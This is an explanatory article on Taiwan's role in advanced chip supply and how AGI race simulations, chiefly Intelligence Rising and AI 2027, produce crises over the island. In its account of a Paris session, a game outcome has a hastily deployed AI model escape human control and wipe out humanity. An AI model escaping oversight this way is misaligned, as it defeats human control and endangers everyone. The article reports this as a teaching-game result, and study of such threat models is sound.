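# Taiwan and advanced chip supply in simulated great-power crises over artificial general intelligence

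## Taiwan's chip industry and how AI crisis exercises work

Since the late 2010s, researchers and officials have used role-playing exercises to think through a race between the United States and China to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do almost any mental task at least as well as a skilled person. Teams play governments and companies, and a facilitator decides what each move achieves. The exercises often lead to a crisis over Taiwan, a self-governing island that Beijing claims and that makes most of the world's most advanced computer chips. People who design and study the exercises disagree about why this happens and how much anyone can learn from it about a real crisis.

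One such exercise is Intelligence Rising. Billy Perrigo (2025) watched a session in Paris and described it in TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*. The twelve players were former officials, academics and AI researchers. About an hour in, when the game had reached 2026, the team playing the United States blocked all chip exports to China to hold back Chinese AI. The facilitator, Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University, told the room that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Perrigo reports no invasion. The teams kept racing and neglected safety research. In the game's 2027, one team deployed a model without being sure it was safe, and the model escaped human control and wiped out humanity.

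Gruetzemacher's ruling seems to assume that Chinese AI developers need chips they cannot make at home, that those chips come from Taiwan, and that losing legal access to them would make Beijing more willing to use force. Anyone can check the first two assumptions against the state of the industry, but the third is a judgement about Beijing that the facilitator was responsible for making in the game.

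### The steps in making an AI chip

The American companies Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom design advanced AI chips but hire another firm to manufacture them, nearly always Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). TSMC is a foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs. According to the Lowy Institute's *Taiwan's two-speed AI economy* (2026), TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips and is also a crucial supplier to the companies trying to challenge Nvidia or depend on it less. A buyer who drops Nvidia for a rival therefore often still relies on TSMC.

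Fabrication comes next, in a plant called a fab. Workers and machines build up the circuits layer by layer on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern of light onto a light-sensitive coating, and other tools then etch away or deposit material along the pattern. The machines come from outside Taiwan. The Dutch company ASML is the world's largest maker of tools for AI chips, according to *TSMC posts 6th straight quarter of record profit* (2026), a Reuters report in The Business Times. The industry labels each generation of manufacturing process in nanometres (nm). A smaller number means a newer process, though it no longer measures any part of the chip. TSMC's newest process in volume production is 2nm.

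Money alone would not replace Taiwan's plants quickly. TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, told investors in July 2026 that developing a new generation of chip technology, building the capacity for it and ramping up output now takes five to seven years, and that "There are no shortcuts" (TSMC, *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026).

AI processors also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor so that data reaches it fast enough to keep it busy. South Korean companies supply most of this memory. The bottom layer of each stack, the base die, is a logic chip that needs a fairly advanced manufacturing process, but it does not have to come from Taiwan. Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC, reports that Samsung has begun making base dies for the newest memory generation on its own 4nm lines.

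The last step is packaging, which joins processor and memory into one unit. TSMC's method is called CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate). Packaging used to be the cheap end of the business, but for AI chips it has become a bottleneck of its own. Zeng puts TSMC's target for CoWoS at 125,000 wafers a month, against 165,000 a month for its 3nm process. Even so, Wei said in October 2026 that TSMC could not fully meet demand for CoWoS despite large expansions every year, according to NOWnews' *台積電法說會重點一次看！* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of his call with investors. Intel sells a competing method, which Wei said did not threaten TSMC's position as customers' first choice. Wei has an interest in saying so, but the shortage suggests that customers agree.

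Taiwan's position in the AI chip supply chain is strongest in fabrication and packaging. It is much weaker in AI chip design, lithography equipment and memory, where American, Dutch and South Korean firms lead, respectively.

### How much of the world's output comes from Taiwan

Published figures for Taiwan's share of chip production measure different things. The Congressional Research Service (2026) says that Taiwan makes about 90% of the world's advanced chips. Klingler-Vidra (2026), in *How Taiwan came to dominate the global chip industry*, says that TSMC makes more than 90% of the most advanced ones. The second figure is for a company that now also runs a fab in Arizona, so it is not strictly Taiwan's share. "Advanced" also has no fixed definition, so Taiwan's share can't be stated more precisely than "around nine in ten".

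The shares of revenue are lower than the 90% figure because they include older chips. TrendForce (2026), a market research firm, put TSMC's share of contract chipmaking revenue at 72% in the first quarter of 2026. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) covers the ten largest contract chipmakers in the second quarter, and TSMC's reported revenue of $40.2 billion was about three-quarters of their total. Zeng expects TSMC's share to be 44% in 2026, but of a wider market that also includes manufacturing by companies that make chips to their own designs.

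TSMC has rivals at the leading edge. Intel and Samsung both got devices with 2nm chips to market in the first quarter of 2026, before TSMC's customers did, as TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes. But Intel's chip was for personal computers and Samsung's was for phones. The AI industry's dependence on TSMC looks closer to total. Wei said in October that every AI customer works with TSMC, and Zavier Wong, an analyst at the trading platform eToro, told the news agency AFP that "Every leading AI chip still runs through its factories" (in The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026)). These remarks are not measurements, and they leave out chips that Chinese firms make for the Chinese market.

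Production outside Taiwan is growing from a small base. The table combines the October schedule in NOWnews with earlier reports on plants already operating, from TrendForce and Focus Taiwan, the English service of Taiwan's Central News Agency.

| Site | Product | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hsinchu and Kaohsiung, Taiwan | 2nm chips | In volume production since late 2025; TSMC expects yearly 2nm capacity to more than double in 2027 |
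| Tainan, Taiwan (two new fabs) | 3nm chips | Due in the first half of 2027 and the first half of 2028 |
| Arizona, first fab | Chips older than the 3nm generation | In commercial production since late 2024 |
| Arizona, second fab | 3nm chips | Building complete, machines going in; due in the third quarter of 2027 |
| Kumamoto, Japan, first fab | Specialty chips, such as image sensors | In volume production since late 2024 |
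| Kumamoto, Japan, second fab | 3nm chips | Due in 2028 |

In the autumn of 2026, Japan makes none of TSMC's leading-edge chips, and Arizona makes none at 3nm or below. In July TSMC added $100 billion to its Arizona programme, bringing the total to $265 billion. Wei guessed that the new money would pay for four or more additional fabs, counting packaging plants, and told an analyst that the timetable would depend on the market. In the same call he announced 13 leading-edge and packaging fabs for Taiwan over the next several years. Packaging in Arizona lags behind fabrication. In January 2026 TSMC was still applying for a permit for an advanced packaging plant there, so an Arizona wafer that needs CoWoS has to be shipped elsewhere before it can become a working AI chip. The Trump administration wants domestic plants to meet 40% of American demand for advanced chips by the end of the president's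 term. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* discusses this goal, which Taiwan has called impossible.

China's position is harder to quantify. According to TrendForce, SMIC, China's largest foundry, narrowed the gap with Samsung's foundry business in the second quarter of 2026. But TrendForce ranks foundries by revenue from all kinds of chips, and much of SMIC's business is in older ones, so the ranking is a poor guide to how many AI processors China can make.

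Washington spent several years tightening its controls on exports to China of cutting-edge chips and the lithography machines needed to make them, as the Munich Security Conference recounted in 2024. The Trump administration then moved to relax the limits on AI chips, arguing that a steady supply of American chips would keep China dependent on them. Critics in Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* respond that Beijing is buying high-end American chips while building up an industry to replace them. Anyone estimating who would gain from a cut in Taiwan's output needs to know how many chips China makes and how many Nvidia chips actually arrive there. The second number can't be inferred from licensing policy. The American players in Paris chose a total ban at a time when the real American government was loosening its restrictions.

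### Taiwan's political status

The People's Republic of China claims Taiwan as part of its territory but has never governed it. The government that lost the Chinese civil war moved to the island in 1949. Taiwan, still officially called the Republic of China, has since become a democracy of 23.4 million people with its own president, army and currency. Most countries, including the United States, have no formal diplomatic relations with it.

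Beijing says it would prefer to bring Taiwan under its rule peacefully but refuses to rule out force. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Taiwan* (2025) concludes that China is rapidly getting closer to being ready to take the island by force. The commission, which advises Congress and generally takes a stern view of Beijing, points to large amphibious assault ships and mobile piers, and judges that China could now begin a blockade or an invasion with little warning. These findings about capability leave open whether, when and why Beijing would act.

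The United States deliberately does not say whether it would fight for Taiwan, a stance usually called strategic ambiguity. No treaty obliges it to defend the island, although journalists often call Taiwan an American ally, as TIME did in its account of the Paris game. The Taiwan Relations Act of 1979 makes it American policy to keep the capacity to resist force against Taiwan, but does not promise to use it. Defenders of strategic ambiguity want Beijing to take into account the chance of war with the United States, and want Taipei to doubt that the United States would come to its rescue if it provoked a war by declaring independence. Others in Washington want firmer signals. In 2021, the same commission urged Congress to strengthen deterrence by funding arms purchases for Taiwan and the deployment of missiles, as the Taipei Times (2021) reported.

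In an exercise, the people playing the US government eventually have to resolve its ambiguity about defending Taiwan by deciding whether to send ships. They usually decide within minutes, without the alliance politics, polling and military advice that would influence a president's decision.

### One turn of Intelligence Rising

The fullest public description of such a game is *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024), written by people who run it. The paper sets out the rules behind 43 games that they facilitated between September 2020 and July 2024. Four teams play the American government, the Chinese government and a technology company from each country, typically Alphabet or Microsoft for the United States and Tencent or Baidu for China. Each team has scores for hard power (military force), soft power (influence, persuasion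 and lawmaking), cyber power and budget, as well as a pool of AI researchers. A game lasts four to six rounds of about half an hour each, according to the players' slides, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*.

One turn might go as follows, using moves that the facilitators list as typical. The teams first talk, and the American government tries to bring the American company into a joint strategy. The Chinese company's players have often moved their chairs to the Chinese government's table without being told to. Each team then chooses two policy actions, at least one of which must be public under the slides' rules. The actions can be almost anything the players can describe. China announces a blockade of Taiwan's chip exports and secretly sends hackers into Alphabet to copy its research. The United States publicly offers more visas to AI researchers and quietly asks Alphabet to develop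 autonomous weapons.

The limit of two actions is meant to make attention scarce. A government that uses one on Taiwan has only one left for everything else, including AI regulation.

Each team also divides its researchers among projects on a technology tree, a chart of which advances unlock which others. The tree has one branch for language and one for systems that learn by acting in complex environments. Both lead through a series of levels towards what the designers call radically transformative AI, roughly AGI. Some projects bring in money or power, while safety research brings benefits only at the end. Teams can keep their research secret.

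All teams commit before they see what the others have chosen, and the facilitator resolves everything together. The slides prescribe six-sided dice for uncertain actions, with a 5 or 6 counting as a success, so each die has a one in three chance of success. They call for "multiple" dice without fixing how many, which leaves considerable leeway. A team rolling three dice has about a 70% chance of at least one success, but about a 26% chance of at least two.

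Then the facilitator narrates the result and changes the scores. In one example from the 2024 paper, a Chinese blockade of Taiwan's chip exports slows research at the American companies and prompts an American response, and global stability falls even though the two sides contain the escalation. Global stability is a shared score that starts at 7 out of 10. The facilitators describe it dropping to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn, mainly because teams have not addressed harms from new AI products or because the United States and China have moved against each other. Everyone loses if the score reaches zero or if any team builds transformative AI without sufficient safety measures. A team wins by building it safely, or by leading every rival by three points in hard power, soft power, cyber power or budget for a full turn.

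Two features of these rules matter a good deal for Taiwan, the length of a turn and the treatment of computing power. Each turn covers about two years, since American elections come every two turns. A naval crisis would develop over days or weeks, so much of the escalation has to happen in the facilitator's narration, where players have little chance to back down or push further. In the version that Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe, a single research score combined researchers, data and compute, and a blockade lowered that score. Players argued over compute so often that the designers later added a separate mechanism for it, at a participant's request.

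### The facilitator's share in the result

The rules leave the largest questions for a single facilitator to decide. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that the format needs significant on-the-spot judgement, and that facilitators differed over matters such as how to resolve the nationalisation of a company or how safe an advanced AI system turns out to be. The three facilitators had also designed the game, and they wrote the paper about it. They acknowledge that all this may push the stories in particular directions.

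Facts about chip supply enter the game the same way. The facilitators had assumed that TSMC's Arizona production would start in 2026 or 2027. In 2024 they worried that 2028 was more likely, which would have made the loss of Taiwan worse than their games had shown. The first Arizona fab began commercial production at the end of 2024, and the second is due in 2027. Such assumptions affect how much damage a blockade does in the game, and players may never learn about them.

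Of the 43 games, 21 took place in Britain, seven in the United States and none in China, and eight were fully remote. Most participants knew more about AI than the general public, and many already worked on its risks or were training to do so. The facilitators noticed that players, who were mostly American and European, were far more comfortable in Western roles than in Chinese ones. So when "China" invades in one of these games, the decision usually reflects what Westerners interested in AI risk expect Beijing to do.

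Other kinds of exercise judge moves differently. In a decision game, the simplest kind, players respond to a prompt and discuss their answers, often with nobody ruling on the consequences. A full-scale war game can run for a week or more and has a separate control team, known as a white cell, to judge the moves. Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise, sits between the two. Its makers designed it mainly for teaching and deliberately built a fast and dangerous arrival of AGI into its rules. Gruetzemacher told TIME that he hoped players would leave with "a more visceral sense of how fast things can go catastrophically wrong". A game with that aim can reveal a path to war that nobody had considered, but it can't show how likely that path is. The facilitators report that Taiwan came up often across the 43 games but did not usually decide them, and that frequency reflects the choices these players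 made under the rulings in those games.

Governments have run their own exercises, but the public knows very little about them. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser to President Biden, told TIME that in 2022 he began planning across several agencies for the possible arrival of AGI. Officials met in the White House Situation Room, with representatives from the Departments of Defense, State, Energy and Commerce, the White House science office and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. They tried to anticipate American and Chinese moves, "playing them against each other," as Sullivan put it, to see how the race might unfold. The details are classified, and he would not disclose how the exercises ended. In the published account, he does not say whether Taiwan came up. These officials had access to intelligence about Chinese intentions and American war plans that no university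 or nonprofit has, so the public record of AGI exercises leaves out some of the best-informed players.

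## Two views of chip dependence: it restrains war, or it invites one

Ross Gruetzemacher told the players in Paris that their chip ban had raised the odds of an invasion, taking a side in an argument older than the AI race. Some argue that Taiwan's chip industry protects the island, because an attack would do too much damage to China and everyone else. Others argue that the industry now gives Beijing a reason to attack, because halting Taiwan's production would hurt American AI far more than Chinese AI.

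### The silicon shield

The phrase "silicon shield" goes back to the journalist Craig Addison, who wrote in 2000, when China was still negotiating its entry to the World Trade Organization and did not have the forces to take Taiwan. According to a 2026 essay in the online publication Domino Theory, Addison argued that the United States, Japan and Europe would not allow China to cut off Taiwan's exports of computer hardware. People who use the phrase today usually add that China itself would lose supplies.

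Addison's half of the case is stronger now than when he made it. Nvidia and AMD rely on TSMC to make their AI chips, and Google and Amazon now do too. Six Taiwanese manufacturers also build more than 90% of the world's AI servers, the machines that house the chips. If an American president let China shut all this down, the country's most valuable industry would lose its supplies. The United States might therefore fight even without a treaty duty, and Chinese planners have to allow for that. American officials made a similar argument for their January 2026 trade agreement with Taipei, which they described as "hardwiring the island's industrial ecosystem into the American economy".

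China still needs Taiwanese chips too, though its need is harder to measure. Domino Theory puts China's 2025 output of AI chips at the equivalent of about 160,000 of Nvidia's most advanced processors, against about 4 million for the United States. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu have acknowledged shortages. In January 2026 Washington opened a legal route for Chinese firms to buy the H200, a TSMC-made Nvidia chip that Huawei is unlikely to match before late 2027. The rule lets Nvidia ship China up to half as many as it sells in the United States. If China attacked Taiwan, its companies would lose access to the best chips they can buy.

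The long peace since Addison wrote fits this account, but it fits other explanations equally well. For many of those years, China's military was too weak to invade Taiwan.

### Chips as a reason to attack

The fullest argument that chip dependence invites war is *Taiwan’s Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, a Lawfare article by two Washington researchers, Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025). They accept that the shield once worked but argue that two changes have weakened it.

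American export controls have reduced Beijing's stake in keeping Taiwan's fabs running. Since 2022 they have cut Chinese companies off from most of the leading-edge AI chips that TSMC makes, so China would now lose less if the fabs stopped.

The AI race could also give China a reason to attack Taiwan. American officials and company heads have said for several years that whoever builds AGI first may gain a decisive economic and military advantage. If Chinese leaders come to believe this, and also believe that the United States is close, they will look for ways to slow it down. Chips are easier to cut off than data or talent because so many of them come from Taiwan, about 130 kilometres from the Chinese coast. A war that stopped production there would deny the United States its supply even if China captured no working fabs. A later section covers whether an invader could use the fabs.

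Powers-Riggs and Bresnick hedge this argument considerably. They say twice that politics will remain the main influence on China's decisions about Taiwan, and they list reasons for Beijing to hold back, including a fragile economy, corruption scandals in the armed forces and the possibility that Chinese leaders regard AGI as hype. As evidence that Beijing is becoming bolder, they cite its 2025 restrictions on exports of rare earths, metals that many electronic products require. This is fairly weak support for a claim about war, because a government can quickly lift a trade restriction.

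Events since August 2025 have both raised and lowered China's dependence on American chips. The H200 decision gave China more to lose from a war. But in November 2025 Beijing banned American AI chips from state-funded data centres and stopped ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, from buying Nvidia's. Either government can cut Chinese purchases at short notice. An H200 already installed in a Chinese data centre would keep working after a war began, so the trade restrains China only while it expects further deliveries.

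### The disagreement as a sum

A single inequality can hold most of this dispute. It simplifies a great deal, and nobody in Beijing is likely to decide on war this way. An attack pays if

P + D > W + S

where

- P is the political value to Beijing of controlling Taiwan
- D is the value of denying chips to the United States
- W is the cost of the war, including any American intervention
- S is the value of the chips that China itself would lose.

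The numbers in the table are invented. P stays at 30 and W at 60 throughout, so only the two chip terms change.

| Situation | D | S | P + D | W + S | Does an attack pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China buys freely, little AI rivalry | 10 | 40 | 40 | 100 | No |
| Export controls, little AI rivalry | 10 | 10 | 40 | 70 | No |
| China buys freely, intense AI rivalry | 45 | 40 | 75 | 100 | No |
| Export controls and intense AI rivalry | 45 | 10 | 75 | 70 | Yes |

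With these numbers, export controls and the AI race make war worthwhile only together, which is close to what Powers-Riggs and Bresnick argue. The table also shows how chips could matter even if politics matters more. In the top row, China would attack only if it valued Taiwan at more than 90, but in the bottom row the threshold is 25. A government that had long wanted the island could go from restraint to war without wanting it any more than before. But a government that put P at 100 would attack in every row, and one that put it at 10 would attack in none.

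The sum leaves out the chance of failure. China would gain P only if it won. It would probably gain some of D even if it lost, because fighting around the island would interrupt the fabs' supplies and shipments whoever won. It would bear W and S in any case. If p is the chance of winning, the condition becomes pP + D > W + S. In the bottom row, China would then need to be more than 83% sure of success, since 25 divided by 30 is about 0.83. At even odds the left side falls to 60 against 70, and the condition fails. Doubts about the readiness of China's armed forces therefore matter a lot here. If Beijing expected to lose, denial would justify an attack only if D alone were above 70, and Powers-Riggs and Bresnick don't claim anything close to that.

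Even if an attack would have a positive payoff, it must also be better than the alternatives. China could build more chips at home, steal AI models, bargain for looser controls or sabotage the fabs. Domino Theory suggests that even a modest use of AI-assisted hacking could degrade TSMC's production with much less political damage than an armed attack. Ruining a month of wafers this way would gain Beijing some of D while risking little of W. So a government that strongly wants to slow American AI has at least as much reason to choose sabotage as invasion, and invasion is the obvious choice only if it also wants the island.

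### Does dependence bring the Americans in?

People who believe in the shield can reasonably object that W should not stay at 60 throughout the table. Greater American dependence on Taiwan increases what China gains by cutting off the supply, but it also gives Washington more reason to fight, so both D and W should rise. In the bottom row, raising W from 60 to 66 is enough to make the attack a net loss for China again. Anyone who argues that American dependence invites war has to explain why it would increase Beijing's gains by more than it increases the American response.

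Powers-Riggs and Bresnick do not answer this directly, but they think political dysfunction in Washington and public fatigue with foreign wars have raised doubts about whether the United States would fight at all. Deterrence depends on how willing Beijing thinks the United States is to fight, and that estimate could fall even while American dependence grows.

Dependence might also make Washington more willing to settle. The online essay *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* considers a scenario in which China blockades Taiwan or seizes outlying islands to extract concessions without a full invasion. The United States might then loosen export controls, or even give China access to technology from TSMC or ASML. American leaders who did not take AGI seriously might consider this a small sacrifice. The chips would increase China's leverage, and China would end up with more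 of them. That outcome doesn't fit the table, where China always loses its supply if it attacks.

Taiwan's government no longer bases its case for foreign support on the silicon shield. President Lai Ching-te told AFP in February 2026 that American support for Taiwan predated the chip industry's importance, and pointed to the Taiwan Relations Act and repeated G7 statements. His deputy foreign minister, Chen Ming-chi, told Foreign Policy, "I'm not a true believer in the silicon shield", and cited geography, values and democracy as older reasons for Taiwan's importance. If they are right, W would stay high even if every leading-edge fab moved abroad. But Taipei had an interest in playing down the shield, because it had just agreed to a large expansion of Taiwanese chipmaking in the United States, and Domino Theory cites polling in which most Taiwanese thought such moves weakened the shield.

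### Acting early

The calculation so far compares attacking with not attacking. A government that has decided it may fight one day also has to choose when. Historians and political scientists call a war preventive when a state fights now because it expects to be in a worse position later.

The bottom row of the table gives China a margin of 5 (75 against 70). Suppose Beijing expects D to fall from 45 to 15 within a few years, because the United States will have fabs elsewhere or will already have built the systems that matter. The sum would then be 45 against 70, and China would no longer gain from a war. This reasoning underlies the "shrinking window of opportunity" that Powers-Riggs and Bresnick describe. They doubt that the United States can become meaningfully independent of Taiwan before 2030, so in their account the pressure to act would be greatest before then.

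Delay might equally help China. If its growing forces brought W down to 45 while D stayed at 45, the sum would improve to 75 against 55, and waiting would be the better choice. S may also fall as China's chip industry grows. Paul Triolo, an analyst cited by Domino Theory, says Huawei aims for 70% self-sufficiency by 2028. A trailing power has a reason to hurry only if its position is getting worse overall, which is hard to judge for a country whose navy and chip industry are growing while its rival's AI improves.

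The argument for haste also assumes that China's leaders believe an AI lead could become permanent, because the leader could use its AI to speed up its own research and keep widening the gap. If a follower could copy each advance six months later, the lead would matter little and would be a poor reason to start a war. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick say it is debatable whether Xi Jinping and other top leaders think AGI is imminent. China's "AI+" policy of July 2025 directs AI towards industries such as manufacturing and robotics, which suggests that the government is more interested in using AI widely than in reaching AGI first.

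In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers commissioned with the research organisation RAND, Sarah Kreps argues that accelerating AGI development could enhance strategic stability. In Taiwan's case, faster development might shorten the period in which China expects to lose the race but still has time to do something about it, though even a short period could be very dangerous.

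Much writing on this subject emphasizes the year 2027. Xi has told the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, to be able to invade Taiwan by then, and Powers-Riggs and Bresnick note that this coincides with predictions of AGI and falls close to a Chinese party congress and to elections in Taiwan and the United States. Axios' *Taiwan 2027* (2025) reports that American intelligence considers the date a deadline for readiness, not necessarily for invasion. *China's Taiwan Tryst and The 2027 Question* (2026), from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, also calls 2027 a capability milestone and describes China's plans as a ladder of coercion meant to win without a landing. August 2027 is also the PLA's centenary, which explains the choice of year without reference to AI. The overlapping dates might make a crisis harder to manage, but they are not evidence that Beijing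 has connected its Taiwan deadline to AGI.

### The argument in written scenarios

Detailed scenarios of the AI race often show Chinese leaders reasoning this way. The best known is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month story about the arrival of superhuman AI in which a fictional American company, OpenBrain, races a Chinese one, DeepCent. The story's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI.

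Taiwan first comes up in the part of the story set in mid-2026. Export controls have left China with about 12% of the world's AI compute, and its best AI models are about six months behind. Party members discuss "extreme measures to neutralize the West's chip advantage", including a blockade or a full invasion. The leadership decides to pool the country's AI researchers and chips in a single national effort and prepare to steal OpenBrain's model.

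Chinese spies steal an American AI model in February 2027. The American president retaliates with cyberattacks, which do little damage, and both countries move forces around Taiwan as a signal. By August, AI systems are speeding up AI research about tenfold in China and twenty-fivefold in America, so the American lead, only two months, is likely to grow. China has 10% of the world's compute against 70% for American companies, and Washington has tightened export restrictions again. Doves in Beijing propose another theft, while hawks urge action against Taiwan, where TSMC still makes more than 80% of American AI chips. China also sounds out American diplomats about an arms control treaty, without success.

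These passages contain every part of the preventive argument: a compute deficit, a rival's lead that looks permanent, and a single place where that rival is vulnerable. Yet China does not attack before the story splits into alternative endings, because its leaders keep finding less drastic options. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, also runs it as a tabletop exercise, in which "sometimes Taiwan gets invaded".

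A footnote to *AI 2027* supports the view that chip dependence restrains war. In the year to mid-2026, it has China adding compute equivalent to 1.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, with 800,000 from Huawei, 450,000 from smuggled chips and 250,000 from legal imports. So even in a scenario where the chip gap drives Beijing to consider war, nearly half of China's new compute comes from foreign-designed chips, most of which TSMC presumably made. An attack on Taiwan would put that supply at risk. The foreign-designed share may really be higher, because *AI 2027* assumes that Huawei makes two million chips in that year, while Domino Theory puts its 2025 output at roughly 200,000. The two periods overlap only in part, but that hardly explains a tenfold difference.

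In a discussion under the online post *AI 2027 versus World War 2027*, one commenter asked for a revised compute forecast in which the United States loses Taiwan's output and China draws roughly level. The commenter worried that neither side in an even race could pause if its AI started behaving dangerously, whereas a company with a comfortable lead could. Another commenter doubted that China would come out ahead, arguing that a war would halt trade between the two countries and cause an economic crisis that would hold back AI in both.

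In *An "Optimistic" 2027 Timeline*, another piece of online fiction that borrows the names OpenBrain and DeepCent, TSMC is destroyed. Both governments rush to build the world's largest chip foundry, but even hopeful estimates put completion more than four years away. OpenBrain keeps the largest computing cluster in the world but can't train models more than about ten times bigger than its current ones. In this version, the loss of Taiwan stops the American lead from growing but doesn't erase it, so a war would achieve little. The result depends on how much compute each side has already installed when the supply stops, which the section on blockades discusses.

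RAND's *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) describes eight possible futures. In the last, "Mushroom Cloud Computing", China sees the United States pulling ahead in AI, fears permanent decline and suffers from being denied advanced semiconductors. It decides on radical action, "perhaps by significantly increasing its efforts to control Taiwan", including military threats. The conflict could then spiral out of control. RAND places this future in a category in which AI development halts.

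The report compares China's position to Japan's before Pearl Harbor, when Japanese leaders under American sanctions preferred a risky war to accepting decline. Japan attacked a stronger country and lost, which suggests that leaders who feel trapped may go to war even when they are likely to lose. But Japan also went to war to seize oil fields in Southeast Asia, and a conquered fab is much harder to operate than an oil well. The report also cites the 2003 invasion of Iraq and Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, as cases where states took military risks to stop a rival from getting a transformative technology. In both, the attackers were far stronger than the target, which had no nuclear weapons. An attack on Taiwan could mean war with the United States, so these cases give little guidance on how much risk Beijing would accept.

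Pavel and colleagues point out that China, unlike the Japan of 1941, has nuclear weapons and deep ties to the world economy, which might restrain it. They also say the scenario assumes that controlling a few key points in the supply chain is enough to stop a rival's AI, which may be false. They chose their scenarios for the size of the consequences, not for likelihood. The 26 people they interviewed, mostly AI experts, saw an earlier set of scenarios that did not include a war over Taiwan. The report therefore shows that researchers at a leading defence think tank find this path to war worth preparing for, but it does not estimate how likely it is.

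### What Chinese officials and scholars have said

Public statements from China offer some evidence that chips figure in its thinking about Taiwan, but very little that it would fight to slow American AI. The most quoted comes from Chen Wenling, an economist who worked at an influential think tank under China's main planning agency. Domino Theory reports that in May 2022 she argued that Beijing should seize TSMC if the West imposed sanctions on China. She was talking about acquiring chips, and she spoke several months before Washington's sweeping AI chip controls and the release of ChatGPT, so she can hardly have had the current AI race in mind.

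A less direct message came in the autumn of 2025, the day after Donald Trump met Xi in South Korea. The Chinese embassy posted on X that a Chinese satellite network had Hsinchu Science Park in view, where TSMC has its headquarters and eight fabs. The embassy aimed the post at "separatist forces", the usual official term for supporters of Taiwanese independence. Domino Theory reads it as a warning about what the United States could lose if export controls continued. The location makes that reading plausible, but the embassy did not cite chips or AI as a reason.

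Chinese officials usually object to American policy on Taiwan on grounds of sovereignty. When Washington announced an arms sale to the island in late 2025, a Chinese embassy spokesman told Axios that it violated the one-China principle, Beijing's position that Taiwan is part of China. Officials would have little reason to admit to a plan for crippling American AI, so their silence is weak evidence that no such plan exists. But outsiders who attribute this motive to Beijing infer it from their own view of China's interests, not from anything its leaders have said.

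Chinese experts who discuss chips tend to focus on making them domestically. Some commentators have called American chips "sugar-coated bullets", a phrase from Mao's time for tempting offers that weaken whoever accepts them. Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, told the state-run Global Times that China must not waver on domestic production even if Washington relaxed its export controls. A country would follow that advice whether it feared sanctions or was preparing for war. In either case, producing its own chips would leave China with less to lose if Taiwan's fabs stopped.

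## The view that Taiwan matters in the games but does not decide them

After 43 games of Intelligence Rising, the largest published record of play, Gruetzemacher and colleagues concluded that Taiwan "often comes up but is not determinative". If chip dependence gives China a reason to attack, people who act out an AI race should often end up in a war over Taiwan, and that war should do much to settle who builds AGI. The games give some support to the first prediction and much less to the second. Gruetzemacher and colleagues worry more that whoever is losing the race will attack the leader by any available means when AGI looks close. On this view, Taiwan is only one possible place for such an attack.

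### How the facilitators collected their evidence

The evidence is mostly what three facilitators remember. Shahar Avin facilitated 20 of the games, James Fox 19 and Ross Gruetzemacher 15, with some overlap. After each game they were supposed to fill in a form with a narrative of the main events and a ranking of eleven themes, including military actions or threats, but they completed it for only 17 of the 43 games. For about a quarter of the games, the facilitator also wrote a report for the client.

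A fourth author, Alexander Saeri, who was not a facilitator, organised the review. He gave each facilitator a document based on that person's own forms. Each facilitator then wrote separate answers to three questions, including one about recurring storylines and strategies. In a joint session, they sorted the answers into clusters. Taiwan became one of twelve clusters under that question, and supply chain disruption became another.

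The facilitators answered separately, which was a sensible precaution, but they had already been exchanging lessons for years, and they acknowledge that their reflections are not independent. The process also produced themes, not counts. The paper's appendix lists the date, facilitator, type of client, location and payment status of every game, but not what happened in it, so readers can't work out how many games had a blockade or how often the United States fought. The facilitators could partly fix this by publishing the 17 forms.

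Five of the games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, where many people already worry about AI, with 20 to 60 players each. The rest usually had 8 to 12 players, from university courses, think tanks, student groups, AI companies and insurers. At least 39 games included someone who worked on AI or was training to do so. The facilitators think this made the stories more realistic, which is plausible for moves about AI research. But the paper has no figures on how many players knew much about the Chinese military or chip manufacturing, and that knowledge matters more for realism about Taiwan.

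### What happened around Taiwan

Military force often played no major role before the endgame. When it did, the dispute was usually over Taiwan or a naval blockade of China. The facilitators rate these episodes as important but generally not a "game changer". Cutting the chip supply tended to slow AI progress without stopping it, and also increased instability and mistrust.

Elsewhere in the paper, Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that players fought over compute in most games. In around a third of the most recent games, compute was the leading factor in China's actions toward Taiwan, and the Chinese military invaded and took over TSMC's plants. This set American and other Western companies back "significantly", because they could get chips only from plants outside Taiwan. In some cases China could also add to its own compute, if it managed to restart production.

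The facilitators do not define "most recent", so it is unclear how many invasions this finding is based on. Counting the games in the appendix gives a wide range of possible numbers.

| If "most recent" means games since | Number of games | A third of them | Share of all 43 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | 30 | 10 | 23% |
| January 2023 | 15 | 5 | 12% |
| August 2023 | 7 | about 2 | about 5% |

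Fox alone ran six of the seven games since August 2023. On the narrowest reading, the finding could come from a couple of games run by one facilitator.

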